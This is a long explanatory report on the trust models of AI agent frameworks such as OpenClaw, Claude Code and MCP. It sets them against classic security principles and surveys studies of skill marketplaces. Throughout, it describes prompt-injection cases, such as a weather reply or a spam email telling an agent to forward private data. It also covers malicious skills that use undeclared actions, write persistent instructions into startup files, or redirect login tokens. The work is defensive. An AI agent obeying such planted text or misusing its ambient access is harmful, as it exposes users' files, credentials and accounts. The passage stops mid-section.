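# Trust models of AI agent frameworks: what a malicious component can do with file, network and code access, and which permission models limit it

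## Agent frameworks and the security ideas behind their trust models

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on its output. The model by itself produces only text. An agent framework runs the model in a loop, carries out the actions specified in its output, such as opening a file or sending a message, and returns the results to the model. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

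Many frameworks also accept components, meaning anything that a third party adds to an agent, such as instructions for filling in tax forms or a connection to a calendar. A component's author is usually a stranger to the user, so someone has to decide what the component may access. That decision rests on the framework's trust model, which is the set of assumptions about which parts of the system people can rely on and what each part may therefore do. Some frameworks state these assumptions, while others leave them implicit in what the code allows. The ideas for judging trust models mostly come from the 1970s and 1980s, when companies and universities began to run many people's programs on one machine.

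### One task through the loop

Pirch and colleagues trace how an agent handles a harmless request, "Document the weather forecast for next week in a spreadsheet." They consider agents like OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appeared in November 2025, runs on the user's computer and freely accepts add-ons.

The loop begins with an event, in this case the user's message, though a timer or a notification from another service could also start it. A gateway checks that the sender has permission to talk to the agent. The framework then assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive: standing instructions, the conversation so far, notes saved from earlier sessions, and descriptions of the available tools and skills. For the weather request, this includes descriptions of a weather service and a spreadsheet tool, and the user's location from the saved notes.

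The framework sends this text to the model, which returns a short structured answer naming the weather tool and its arguments, such as a town and a range of dates. No tool has run yet. The framework parses the answer, calls the weather service and appends the forecast to the list of messages. Then it runs the model again on the longer list. The new output names the spreadsheet tool and supplies the rows to write, so the framework writes the file and appends the result. On the next pass, the output signals that the task is complete, and the framework sends the user a reply. A cap on the number of steps ends the loop if that signal never comes.

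The user may see only the final reply. Pirch and colleagues point out that the intermediate messages can contain private data that nobody meant to display, and these messages remain available to every later step of the loop.

### Tools, skills, plugins and MCP servers

A tool is a named function with defined arguments that the framework can run for the model. Typical tools write files, search the web or run commands, and most agents come with a core set.

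Tools can also run outside the framework, in an MCP server, which is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Because the protocol is a shared standard, one calendar server can work with many different agents. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's blog, a request contains only a tool's name, "search", one argument, "otters", and labels for the protocol version and the calling application. The server's own code determines what it does with the request. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them automatically. It recommends keeping a human in the loop but doesn't prescribe how users should interact with tools. Elsewhere, the Model Context Protocol documentation attributes the protocol's power to "arbitrary data access and code execution paths".

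A skill is a different sort of thing. It is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a task. Anthropic (2025), the company behind the Claude models, created the most common format and published it as an open standard in December 2025. The only compulsory file holds a name, a description and the instructions. Consider a skill that extracts text from PDF files, much like an example in Agent Skills' *Specification*. As the Agent Skills overview explains, the agent loads it in three stages:

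1. At startup only the name and description enter the context, around a hundred tokens (word fragments) per skill.
2. When a task seems to match the description, the agent reads the full instructions into the context.
3. The agent follows the instructions, opening further files or running the folder's scripts where the task calls for it.

The standard puts no restrictions on how an author writes the instructions, which are prose for a model to interpret. The model selects the tool calls at run time, so the same skill can produce different calls depending on the model, the task and the rest of the context. Pirch and colleagues call it a common misconception that a skill fixes a precise sequence of actions. Given an ordinary PDF, the agent might run the skill's own script, but given a scanned one, it might look for character-recognition software or write a new program. This matters for security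 because someone who reads a tool's code can in principle work out what the tool will do, while reading a skill's instructions gives only a fair idea of what an agent will do with them. The scripts in the skill's folder are ordinary code, and once they start they do what their author wrote, whatever the instructions say about them.

Anthropic defines a plugin for Claude Code, its programming agent, as a directory of skills, MCP servers and other components that the agent "installs and loads as one unit". A user who wants one skill from a plugin may therefore also get a server and several scripts. Pirch and colleagues use the word more loosely for any skill or tool that a user has installed.

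### Text that steers actions

In ordinary software, programmers decide beforehand which operations a program can perform and under what conditions. A spreadsheet program, for example, won't send email just because a cell contains a sentence about email. If input does take control of a conventional program, engineers treat that as a bug and fix it. In an agent, the model's output determines which function runs next and with what arguments. That output depends on all the text in the context, so anyone who can get text into the context has some influence over what the agent does.

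The context also doesn't separate instructions from data. The user's request, the developer's rules, a skill's instructions and the reply from the weather service all go into one list of messages. Frameworks can label these by origin, and developers can train models to treat text according to its label, but the model still processes everything together, and following the labels is a learned tendency. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they studied, including OpenClaw, feed trusted and untrusted data into a shared context. The output of one tool can therefore alter how the agent uses the next. Many agents also give the model written security rules, but these too depend on the model following them, and later text can override them.

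Prompt injection exploits this arrangement with text that a model reads as material for its task but follows as an instruction. Suppose the weather service's reply contained, alongside the temperatures, a sentence asking the agent to forward the user's calendar to some address. The model should treat that sentence also as data. If it calls the email tool instead, the injection has worked. The injection can also outlast the task, because agents save notes for later sessions and may include the planted text. Pirch and colleagues see no prospect of making models resistant to such manipulation in the foreseeable future, and they treat the model as wholly untrusted, in the role that a user has in an operating system.

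A malicious skill is a simpler attack than prompt injection in one respect. The agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions, so the attacker does not need to disguise them as data. Even a perfect defence against prompt injection, one that stopped models from ever obeying text in a web page or a tool's reply, would not stop a malicious skill.

### Principles from the age of shared computers

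If nobody can count on the model to refuse, the software around it has to set the limits. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for such software. It presents them as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a sign of possible trouble and a reason to review the design.

The best-known of these security ideas is least privilege, which holds that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to investigate when something goes wrong. The weather task, for example, needs a forecast service and one spreadsheet, but not the mailbox. But an agent's job changes with each message, and a list of privileges that covers every job the user might think of is long. *The Structure of Authority (2005)* describes the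 same problem in ordinary programming, where common practice "grants excess authority for the sake of functionality". It argues that a system can tell how much authority is enough only when somebody makes a request. That seems right for agents, and it makes privileges fixed at installation look like a poor fit.

Complete mediation means checking every access to every object against a rule before it happens. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They were also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the authority may have changed since. Identifying the source of a request is very hard with agents. A model might call the email tool just after processing the user's message, two skills and a web page, and the call doesn't record which of them led to it.

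Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system should deny access unless a rule permits it. That way, a forgotten rule stops a legitimate program from working, and its user complains. If the rules listed prohibitions instead, a forgotten rule would allow access that should have been denied, and quite possibly nobody would notice for years.

These principles govern who gets access. They are less useful against a program that needs private data to do its work and then passes the data on. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) had addressed this case two years earlier. A customer runs a service, a program written by someone else, and gives it data to process. Even when all the access rules hold, the service can harm the customer in two ways. It may do the job badly, which leaves wrong results as evidence, or it may leak the data to the service's owner, generally without any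 sign. Confinement means constraining the service so that it cannot leak.

Lampson listed several ways a service could leak data. It could write the data to a file that the service's owner can read, send the owner a message, encode the data in its bill, or vary the load on the machine in a pattern that another program can observe. Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson thought this rule quite impractical. The alternative is a rule of transitivity, under which any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. The PDF skill is a service in Lampson's sense. It has to read the document, but the user wants to be sure that it cannot leak the contents, and correct output doesn't prove that.

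### Ambient authority, capabilities and the confused deputy

Programs with no malicious code can also do harm. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The operators gave a compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

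Hardy considered and rejected the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse that one file name, but other files in the directory were sensitive too. It could refuse the whole directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. On Hardy's account, the trouble was that the compiler had authority from both the system's operators and the user, and could not specify which it meant to use for a given file. This made it a confused deputy, a program that holds authority for one purpose and exercises it for another at somebody else's prompting. Tymshare added a way for a program to switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. An agent that opens a file because a web page mentioned it is in much the same position as the compiler, since the web page supplies the file name and the agent opens the file with the user's permissions.

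*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls the underlying condition ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world where doors have no keys and open for anyone deemed worthy. File permissions on Unix-like systems such as Linux work this way. A program asks for a file by name, and the system allows or denies the request based on the account the program runs under. Two programs started by the same person therefore normally get the same access, even if they do very different jobs.

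The alternative is a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as "an unforgeable ticket". The ticket both names a thing and gives whoever presents it the right to use that thing. Under this model, Hardy's compiler would have held a capability for the statistics file and received another from the user for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler, so the file would have been safe without any extra check.

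Two Unix programs for copying a file show the contrast. A user gives cp two file names, and cp opens the files itself, so it needs the right to open any file the user might name. With cat, the shell can open both files first and pass cat the open connections, called file descriptors, which Miller and colleagues regard as nearly capabilities. For this job cat doesn't need the right to open any files, but on an ordinary Unix system it has that right anyway, because authority there is ambient.

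Miller and colleagues answer the long-standing objections that nobody can take back a capability and that a holder can pass it to anyone. An owner who may want to withdraw access can hand out a capability for reaching a go-between that forwards requests, and later stop the forwarding. In the systems they describe, a program can pass a capability only to a party it already has a capability to reach, so a program with no connection to the outside cannot give its access away.

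The second answer depends on the system keeping capabilities separate from data. If a capability is only a string of characters, it can go anywhere text can, and the critics are right. Agents are prone to this problem because a model's context is largely text, and the model can copy a password or access key from it into the arguments of any tool call. To use capabilities properly, a framework would have to keep them outside the context and give the model only labels for them, much as a Unix program refers to an open file by number while the operating system holds the real reference.

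## How an installed component gets the user's authority

A user installs a skill by copying its folder to a place where the agent looks for skills. The agent will then follow the skill's instructions. Since the agent already has the user's files, network connection and logins as ambient authority, the skill can use them through the agent. Installation doesn't create an account or hand over a password and, as Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Maliciousness*, it doesn't give the skill any privilege that the agent lacked before.

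### From the folder to a running script

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) traces a skill from its author to its execution. The paper's sample skill, whose description begins "Extract text and tables from PDF files", does the same job as the PDF skill described earlier.

At startup, the framework loads a skill's name and description into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any conversation. Li and colleagues describe the result as operator-level trust. The skill author's text has the same standing as instructions from whoever runs the agent, and nothing marks it as coming from a third party. Models vary in how far they will follow such text against the user's wishes.

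When the user asks for the text of a contract in PDF form, the model judges whether the skill's description fits. Li and colleagues write this step as a function r(q, m), which equals 1 if a skill with name and description m suits the request q, and 0 if it doesn't. The model works out the value by reading q and m, rather than by looking it up in a table. The skill's author writes m, but q comes from the user, so Li and colleagues overstate the author's power when they conclude that the author controls both inputs. Still, an author can write a description that fits a great many requests.

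According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, once Claude Code loads a skill's full instructions, they normally stay in the context for the rest of the session. The PDF skill's text is therefore still part of the model's input an hour later, when the user is answering email.

Following the instructions, the agent then runs the extraction script with an ordinary shell command. On a personal computer without a sandbox, the operating system runs the script under the user's account. The model receives only what the script prints, not its source code, so a message such as "12 pages extracted" looks the same whether the script read one file or a thousand. A framework that checks tool calls can check only the command that started the script.

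In Claude Code, a skill's instructions can also contain shell commands. The framework runs them and inserts their output before the model receives the text. Anthropic calls this preprocessing, "not something Claude executes", and provides a setting that turns it off for skills from users, projects and plugins.

A model with excellent judgement could ignore the skill's written instructions or refuse to run its script, but once the script starts, the model cannot control what it does.

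### The action space, the declared scope and the consent gap

Li and colleagues use set notation to describe how much a skill can reach. A is the action space, everything the agent can do, including file operations, network calls and starting other programs. D is the declared scope, the part of A that the skill's description and optional header fields mention. A \ D, read "A minus D", is everything the agent can do that the skill's author didn't mention there. The Agent Skills standard doesn't require D to be complete or require products to restrict a skill to D, which leaves A \ D open to every installed skill.

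Take an invented and much simplified agent that can do seven things:

1. read the PDF that the user chose
2. write the extracted text to a new file
3. read any other file in the user's account
4. change or delete existing files
5. run programs
6. exchange data with addresses on the internet
7. send messages from the user's accounts

The PDF skill's description covers items 1 and 2. So A has seven members, D has two, and A \ D has five.

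Some of the five have legitimate uses. The extraction script is a program, so the agent needs item 5 to do the job. The instructions in Li and colleagues' sample, which is not malicious, also have the agent download PDFs from the network. This is item 6, which the description doesn't mention. A \ D therefore contains both possible abuses and ordinary steps that the author didn't think to list, and the user can't tell from the description which of them the skill will use.

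A belongs to the agent, so it is the same for every skill. A skill that only explains a company's preferred date format might declare no actions, leaving all seven undeclared. By this measure, the skill that appears to do the least has the largest undeclared remainder.

The consent gap is the difference between what the user approved and what the skill can then do. The user considers D at installation, and perhaps reads the instructions, but the skill can use all of A at run time. According to Li and colleagues, the gap is made worse because the approval persists, covers all actions alike, and survives changes to the skill's content.

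Approval of the PDF skill persists, so nobody has to approve it again the next day or in an unrelated session. A skill can also affect sessions that never use it. Many agents load standing instructions at startup from files such as AGENTS.md, and any skill that can write to the disk can change those files.

Installing a skill approves all its actions at once, so the user approves deleting a folder along with reading a PDF, even though they may be unable to undo the deletion. How far this holds depends on the product. In Claude Code, the user's permission settings still apply while a skill is active, so the agent may have to ask before running a command. OpenClaw agents by default run commands on the owner's computer without asking, according to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*.

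The approval survives changes because it attaches to the skill's identity, not to the text the user saw. If the author, or somebody who has taken over the author's account, edits the instructions, the new version inherits the old approval once it reaches the user's machine. Claude Code watches the skill folders and picks up an edited instruction file during the current session. OpenClaw picks it up on the agent's next turn, according to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, 2,871 skills depend on outside software, and 2,830 of those name at least one item without fixing its version. A later release of that software can change what the skill runs without any change to the skill's folder.

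Li and colleagues treat this trust model as fixed by the standard, but a product can still track versions. OpenClaw's *Skills* documentation describes a library for shared installations that gives each saved version of a skill a fingerprint computed from all its files. A session keeps the version it started with, even if someone publishes a newer one. New sessions can still use the newer version, so the library doesn't tie approval to the text that somebody read.

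### What each format loosened

Li and colleagues compare skills with two earlier ways of extending a language model, both of which gave a component less access.

ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024, connected ChatGPT to outside services. A developer wrote a manifest that listed the operations the service offered and the type of each argument, and the model could request only those operations. The plugin's code ran on its provider's servers. OpenAI put every plugin through automated and human checks before listing it, and users switched plugins on for one conversation at a time.

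This arrangement protected the user's computer better than it protected the user's data. If a plugin extracted text from PDFs, its author's server would have had to receive the document or a link to it, and no manifest could control what the author then did with it. Lampson's concern that a service might leak its customer's data fully applied.

Plugins were also tedious to write. The manifest required programming knowledge, and the format couldn't express a procedure with many steps. Few developers or users adopted plugins, and OpenAI shut the system down on April 9, 2024.

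MCP followed in November 2024 and addressed a different problem. Connecting ten applications to twenty tools could require 200 separate pieces of software, one for each pair. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool has to support MCP only once, which reduces the total to thirty. An MCP server still declares its tools with typed arguments, but how much protection this gives depends on the agent that connects to it. MCP dropped the compulsory review, and people typically install servers directly from developers' code repositories. A server may also run on the user's computer with the user's access.

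Skills, introduced in October 2025, also removed the typed interface. Someone who knows how the accounts department files its invoices can create a working skill by describing the process in ordinary language. The skill's folder can also hold scripts, so authors can ship code in the format that requires the least of them.

| | ChatGPT Plugins (2023–24) | MCP (2024) | Agent Skills (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
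| What the author writes | A typed list of remote operations | A server program with typed tools | Instructions in prose, with optional scripts |
| Review before publication | Compulsory | Not compulsory | Not compulsory, though some marketplaces scan |
| Declaration of scope | Binding | Typed, but protection depends on the agent | Optional, and the standard requires no enforcement |
| Where the code runs | The provider's servers | Sometimes the user's computer | Each product decides |
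| Isolation | The user's computer runs no plugin code | Each product decides | Each product decides |

Li and colleagues call the move from plugins to skills a security regression, and by these measures it was. But plugins were safe partly because they could do so little. A plugin ran remotely and could only answer typed requests, which made its manifest easy to review but meant it couldn't tidy a folder or run a user's tests.

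The bottom rows of the table depend on the product running the skill, not on the skill format. The same skill runs in a sandbox when a developer uses it through the Claude API, Anthropic's interface for other companies' software, and with the user's full access in Claude Code. Claude Code now also offers modes that isolate files and network connections, but the user has to choose them. "Skills can read all your files" therefore describes one product on certain settings. Regardless of product, the standard has the model receive prose instructions mixed with data, and it doesn't require authors to declare what a skill needs.

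Isolation is harder to set up because someone has to decide what the PDF skill's sandbox should contain, and the author never had to state what the skill requires. Li and colleagues argue that without a binding declaration nobody can verify any decision about isolation. This goes a little too far, since a sandbox that contains one document and has no network connection is plainly tight enough for extracting text. Their point holds better for a skill that needs a login or an online service, where the right limits depend on details that the author knows and the user doesn't.

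### The "allowed-tools" field

The optional "allowed-tools" header field, where an author can list tools by name, appears to limit what a skill can do. If it listed only the file-reading tool, a reader would naturally assume that the skill could only read files.

The standard specifies little about how the field works. Willison (December 2025) called the standard "quite heavily under-specified" and quoted its warning that support for the field "may vary between agent implementations". Li and colleagues later reported that Claude Code applies the list when authorising tools, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, ignores it. A skill in the SDK would then run with whatever set of tools the host application grants, "rather than the one its author specified". This wording treats the list as a limit, but Pandey and colleagues, writing in October 2026, describe the field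 as "a grant, not a restriction".

Anthropic's current documentation supports Pandey and colleagues' account. When a skill runs in Claude Code, the agent can use the listed tools without asking the user, until the user sends the next message. Every other tool remains available under the user's normal permission settings. Anthropic now documents that the field also pre-approves tools in the Agent SDK, for personal and project skills. Li and colleagues had reason for their claim about the SDK, because an earlier version of Anthropic's page stated that the field did not apply there. That statement appeared under the heading "Tool Restrictions", which may have encouraged people to see the field as a limit.

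So if the PDF skill's author lists only the file-reading tool, all seven actions are still in A. The list changes which of them the agent can perform without asking the user. An author who lists the shell can let the agent run commands during that turn without asking, and Anthropic warns that "a skill can grant itself broad tool access". If a skill arrives inside a project's files, the list has no effect until the user accepts a dialog saying that they trust the folder.

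Claude Code does have a field that restricts a skill, "disallowed-tools", which removes the named tools while the skill is active, until the user's next message. Anthropic added it for its own product, and it isn't one of the six header fields in the standard. The skill's author fills it in, so it can keep an honest author's skill from using the wrong tool by mistake, but a malicious author will leave it out.

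Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces in July and August 2026 to see how skill authors use the allowed-tools field. A language model read each skill's folder and inferred what its contents could do. Of the 6,061 skills with readable headers, only 770 listed any tools. The researchers compared those lists with the inferred abilities in five categories. Of the 770 lists, 457 (59%) left out something the skill could do, most often running commands or using the network, and 304 included something the skill had no apparent use for. These counts include 157 lists with both faults. The remaining 166 lists matched. The comparison excluded passwords and other credentials because the field cannot express them.

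Earlier studies of phone apps and browser extensions found the reverse: developers requested more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. An app can't use a permission it didn't request, so its developer requests generously, whereas a skill can use tools its author never listed. Omitting a tool from the list misleads reviewers, but the user is still asked to confirm the tool's use, while listing an unneeded tool removes that confirmation.

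The percentages need some caution because most of the researchers work at Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and no outside party has evaluated the scanner. The low take-up doesn't depend on the scanner's judgement, though, since seven in eight skills have no list for it to check.

### OpenClaw's single trusted owner

OpenClaw's developers document trust assumptions that many products leave unstated. They build a personal assistant for one owner, or for a team whose members trust each other. They treat each gateway, the program that takes in messages and passes them to the agent, as a single trust boundary. Under this model, people who don't trust one another should run separate gateways, ideally under separate user accounts or on separate machines.

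Within that boundary, the agent works for the computer's owner, who is already entitled to run any command on it. An assistant that has to ask each time is also slower and more annoying to use. The developers therefore call the absence of approval prompts "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself".

OpenClaw plugins run inside the gateway's own process, and the developers tell owners to treat plugins and skill folders as trusted code. OpenClaw's security policy gives an installed plugin "the same trust level as local code" on the machine. People have installed programs on their own computers on much the same terms for decades, and whoever runs the installer is responsible for what it installs.

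One merit of this position is that it doesn't promise protection the software doesn't provide. The developers describe the optional approval prompts as guardrails and direct anyone who needs a strong boundary to sandboxes and separate machines. They advise owners to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage that could result. They think most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked", so it makes sense to control who can send messages. On a regular installation, according to OpenClaw's *Security* page, the gateway accepts connections only from the same computer, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message.

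In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) write that OpenClaw's design assumes the operator installed every loaded skill and that each one reflects the operator's intent. The second assumption is the weak point, because even when the operator did install the skill, as is usual, a stranger wrote it and the operator may have seen little more than its description.

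OpenClaw's defences against outsiders don't protect against installed skills, because they check the identity of people who send messages, and a skill's author doesn't have to send one. An unknown person who messages the agent gets a pairing code. But if the owner installs a skill that person wrote, its text enters the agent's context without that check. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the framework doesn't distinguish this text from instructions that the owner wrote.

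The developers tell owners on one page to treat skill folders as trusted code and restrict who can change them. On another page, they warn owners to treat third-party skills as "untrusted code" and read them before enabling them. The two pieces of advice can be reconciled, because the software trusts whatever is in the folder and the owner therefore has to be careful about what goes in. But safety then depends on how well the owner reviews each skill. A skill's instructions don't determine exactly what the agent will do, a script may be long or hard to follow, and the text may change after the owner has read it.

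By default, OpenClaw does little to check components when they are installed. It treats its public marketplace, ClawHub, as a trusted source for plugins and shows its warning about new sources only for packages from elsewhere. Yet in an analysis that ran from February to May 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified five malicious skills that ClawHub's screening had not blocked. OpenClaw can run a policy program that allows or blocks each installation, but the owner has to supply it.

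Choosing which skills an agent may use doesn't reduce A either. OpenClaw has a setting for this, which controls which skills the agent can find, but the developers caution that it is "not a host shell authorization boundary". An agent that can run commands keeps that ability however many skills it is allowed to use.

The trust model also determines what OpenClaw's developers will fix. They don't act on reports of prompt injection that doesn't bypass a policy, a login check or a sandbox. Their security policy lists reading files and running commands as expected behaviour for a plugin. GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), an entry in a public database of security advisories, also records that plugins run as trusted code. A malicious plugin that reads its owner's private files is using access that OpenClaw gives every plugin, so the owner can't expect a security update to remove it.

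## Why agents need files, networks and code, and what a malicious component can do with them

Almost everything an agent does on a computer consists of reading or writing files, calling online services or running code. People install agents for these capabilities, and a malicious component can misuse all of them.

### Reading and writing files

An agent needs to read files to extract text from a contract, add up a folder of receipts or work out why a program crashed. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025), an analysis of MCP server code, lists document indexing, log processing and configuration management among the ordinary reasons servers use files.

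On most personal computers, a program with permission to read files can open everything the user's account can, from tax returns to the keys that log programs in to other services. Many programs keep their keys in predictable places, as Li and colleagues point out, so a malicious component doesn't have to search for them. Other keys are stored in environment variables, settings that a program receives when it starts. A script can read these without opening a file, so a record of file access won't show that it did.

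Running a component as a separate program doesn't change this. According to *My Credentials, Please* (2026), an MCP server on the user's computer typically has the user's file permissions. The tool approval prompt doesn't limit which folders the server can open.

Without write access, the PDF skill could display the contract's text but not save it, and the agent in the weather example couldn't fill in its spreadsheet. With write access, a malicious component can delete the user's files, or encrypt them and demand payment, even without a network connection. Small changes to a file may be worse, because a user will probably notice that an invoice is missing and can restore it from a backup, but might pay an altered one without noticing the new account number.

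### Calling services and running code

The weather request fails without a network connection, and so does any task that involves email, a shared calendar or an online shop. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, searched 1,520 skills from ClawHub for text and code that suggested particular capabilities. They found signs of outbound network access in 70.5% of the skills and signs of file reading in 45.6%. The network figure is more reliable, because when a language model relabelled 50 of the skills, its labels agreed moderately well with the search results on network access but hardly better than chance on file reading.

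A component that can call services can send data out. Even a request to fetch a forecast carries information to the server, and the component determines what that information is. Willison (2025), *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes the possible outward channels as "almost limitless", since even loading an image or offering the user a link can pass data to an attacker.

If the agent holds the user's logins, the component can also act in the user's name. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub, where programmers store code in project folders called repositories. An agent asked to summarise the open issues in one repository needs two read-only tools. An older, broad type of access token gives it about 40 tools that work in every repository the user can access, and 16 of them can write.

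Code execution is harder to replace with a list of narrow tools. A programming agent has to run tests to check whether its fix worked. An agent with a scanned PDF may need character-recognition software, and one that has to total a large table will do better with a short program than with the model's estimate.

Permission to run code usually brings file and network access with it. When one program starts another, the operating system normally runs the new process under the same user account, with access to the same files, network connection and saved logins. If a framework restricts its file-reading tool to a single folder but lets the agent run scripts, a script can still open the user's other files because it doesn't go through that tool. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), a study of how injected text can misuse MCP servers, describes servers for executing commands as able to both collect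 private data and send it out.

### What combinations allow

A component that reads a password but cannot pass it on hasn't yet done any harm. If it can also send data out, it can steal the password. A reviewer who considers permissions one at a time can easily miss this risk, particularly if the permissions belong to different components.

Wang and colleagues tested for such cases by defining ten risky combinations of capabilities. Of their 1,520 skills, 869 matched at least one combination on their own. The other 651 form 211,575 possible pairs, and 47,075 of these (22%) matched a combination that neither skill matched alone. The most common was file reading with outbound network access, in 33,708 pairs. These counts greatly overstate the danger, because only about one in five of the 200 matches the researchers reviewed by hand was a real risk. Wang and colleagues roughly estimate that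 about 4% of the pairs pose a real risk.

In an agent with broad access, a malicious skill can act alone because it can use everything the agent can. Pairs of skills matter more when a framework gives each skill separate permissions. A skill without network access could then write private data to a shared file, and a skill with network access could read it. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) also counts the agent's conversation as a channel for such transfers, and notes that approving two skills separately doesn't authorise every transfer of data between them. Lampson's transitivity rule was meant to stop the same kind of leak between programs.

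Write access is more dangerous when it includes files that the agent loads at startup. A malicious skill can add a sentence to the agent's standing instructions, and uninstalling the skill deletes its folder but not that sentence. The agent will load the sentence in every later session and, as Li and colleagues note, has no basis for distinguishing it from one the user wrote. *ASTELD* (2026) describes the same effect in OpenClaw, where changes to the agent's memory files survive a restart. After removing a malicious skill, the user therefore also has to check the startup files.

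Settings files can be worse, because the framework applies them without the model making any decision. Li and colleagues cite two flaws that the security firm Check Point documented in Claude Code. One let a malicious project's settings run commands at startup, before the user saw the trust dialog. The other let the settings redirect the agent's traffic, including its login tokens, to an attacker's server. In both cases the settings came with a project, but a skill that can write to disk may be able to change settings too.

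### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In June 2025 Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to three features that together expose an agent's user to data theft:

1. access to the user's private data
2. exposure to untrusted content, meaning any mechanism that could bring text or images under an attacker's control to the model
3. the ability to "externally communicate" by some route that an attacker could use to steal the data

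The attack is a form of prompt injection. GitHub's MCP server had all three features: it could read public issues, which anyone can write, read private repositories, and propose code changes that exposed the private data. Companies usually fix such a flaw in their own products by closing the outward channel. Nobody does this for users who combine tools from several sources, so Willison advises them to avoid combining the three features at all.

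Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design rule. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent must have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- It can "process untrustworthy inputs".
- It can "have access to sensitive systems or private data".
- It can "change state or communicate externally".

Some tasks need all three without starting a new session, which Meta defines as a fresh context window. For these tasks, the agent should not operate autonomously and needs at least supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". The rule's stated purpose is to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection.

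Meta's main example is an assistant that manages email. A spam message contains instructions to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them to an attacker. The developer can prevent this by letting the assistant process mail only from trusted senders, denying it access to real private data, or letting it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent may also change which two properties it has during a session. For instance, it could browse the internet without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems.

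Meta modeled the rule on a 2019 guideline for Chromium browser programmers. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes the guideline as allowing at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's mention of changing state, because the trifecta covers only data theft. But he objected to Meta's diagram labelling each pair of properties "safe", because an agent that processes untrusted input and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" was meant to include any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without access to them could change things only in an isolated place such as a tight sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

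### When the component itself is hostile

Willison and Meta were both concerned with outside text misleading an honest agent. Suppose instead that the PDF skill's author is malicious. The attack could be in the skill's instructions or in its script, and the two rules fare differently against them.

Malicious instructions in a skill fit the trifecta reasonably well. They are text that an attacker controls, and the skill's name and description reach the model as soon as the agent starts. The context therefore contains untrusted content even if the user keeps the agent away from web pages and strangers' email. On a strict reading of Meta's rule, installing a stranger's skill uses one of the two permitted properties, so the agent could then have private data or the ability to act on the outside world, but not both. Unless the developer restricted where the agent could write, even saving the text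 of a private contract would break the rule, because writing a file changes state.

A malicious script doesn't have to mislead the model, so theft no longer requires untrusted content. Private data and an outward channel are enough, and Meta's rule permits that pair when the agent's inputs are trustworthy. One of Meta's examples is an internal programming agent that can access and change production systems. Its developers protect it by filtering the data in its context window by author. But a script's source code never enters the context window, so this filter wouldn't catch it. Developers could close the gap by counting installed code as an untrustworthy input, but Meta's post discusses inputs as data that the model processes.

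| Properties the agent has | Injected text in an honest agent | A hostile script |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input and private data | Can't send the data out | Can't send the data out, provided the limit covers the script's own process |
| Untrusted input and external action | Finds no private data to steal | Finds no private data to steal, but can misuse the connection and the computer's processing power |
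| Private data and external action | Doesn't reach the model | Can steal or destroy the data |

Meta's email example shows why the proviso in the table's first row matters. The restriction on recipients is in the tool that sends messages, and a script that opens its own network connection bypasses that tool. The restriction therefore has to apply to the script's process as well.

Counting properties by session also works less well here, because a new session clears the context but leaves the skill installed and any changes to the startup files in place. Parkinson and colleagues, who build Meta's rule into their proposal, assume that the agent's context, memory and caches disappear when a session ends. That assumption fails if a component has written to a startup file.

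A hostile component needs only one property to do some kinds of harm. With write access, it can delete a folder of photographs without reading them or contacting anyone. Meta presents its rule as an addition to least privilege and lists excessive privileges among the problems the rule doesn't solve. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) treats hostile components as a separate problem with its own requirement, "tool integrity", under which software must confine every component to its declared interface and documented behaviour. That would stop the malicious PDF script only if the skill came with a declaration precise enough to enforce.

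### Credential leaks, accidental and deliberate

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often skills expose passwords, access keys and similar secrets. The study used a random sample of 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a skill marketplace, as of February 12, 2026. Keyword searches and code analysis narrowed the sample to 3,156 candidates.

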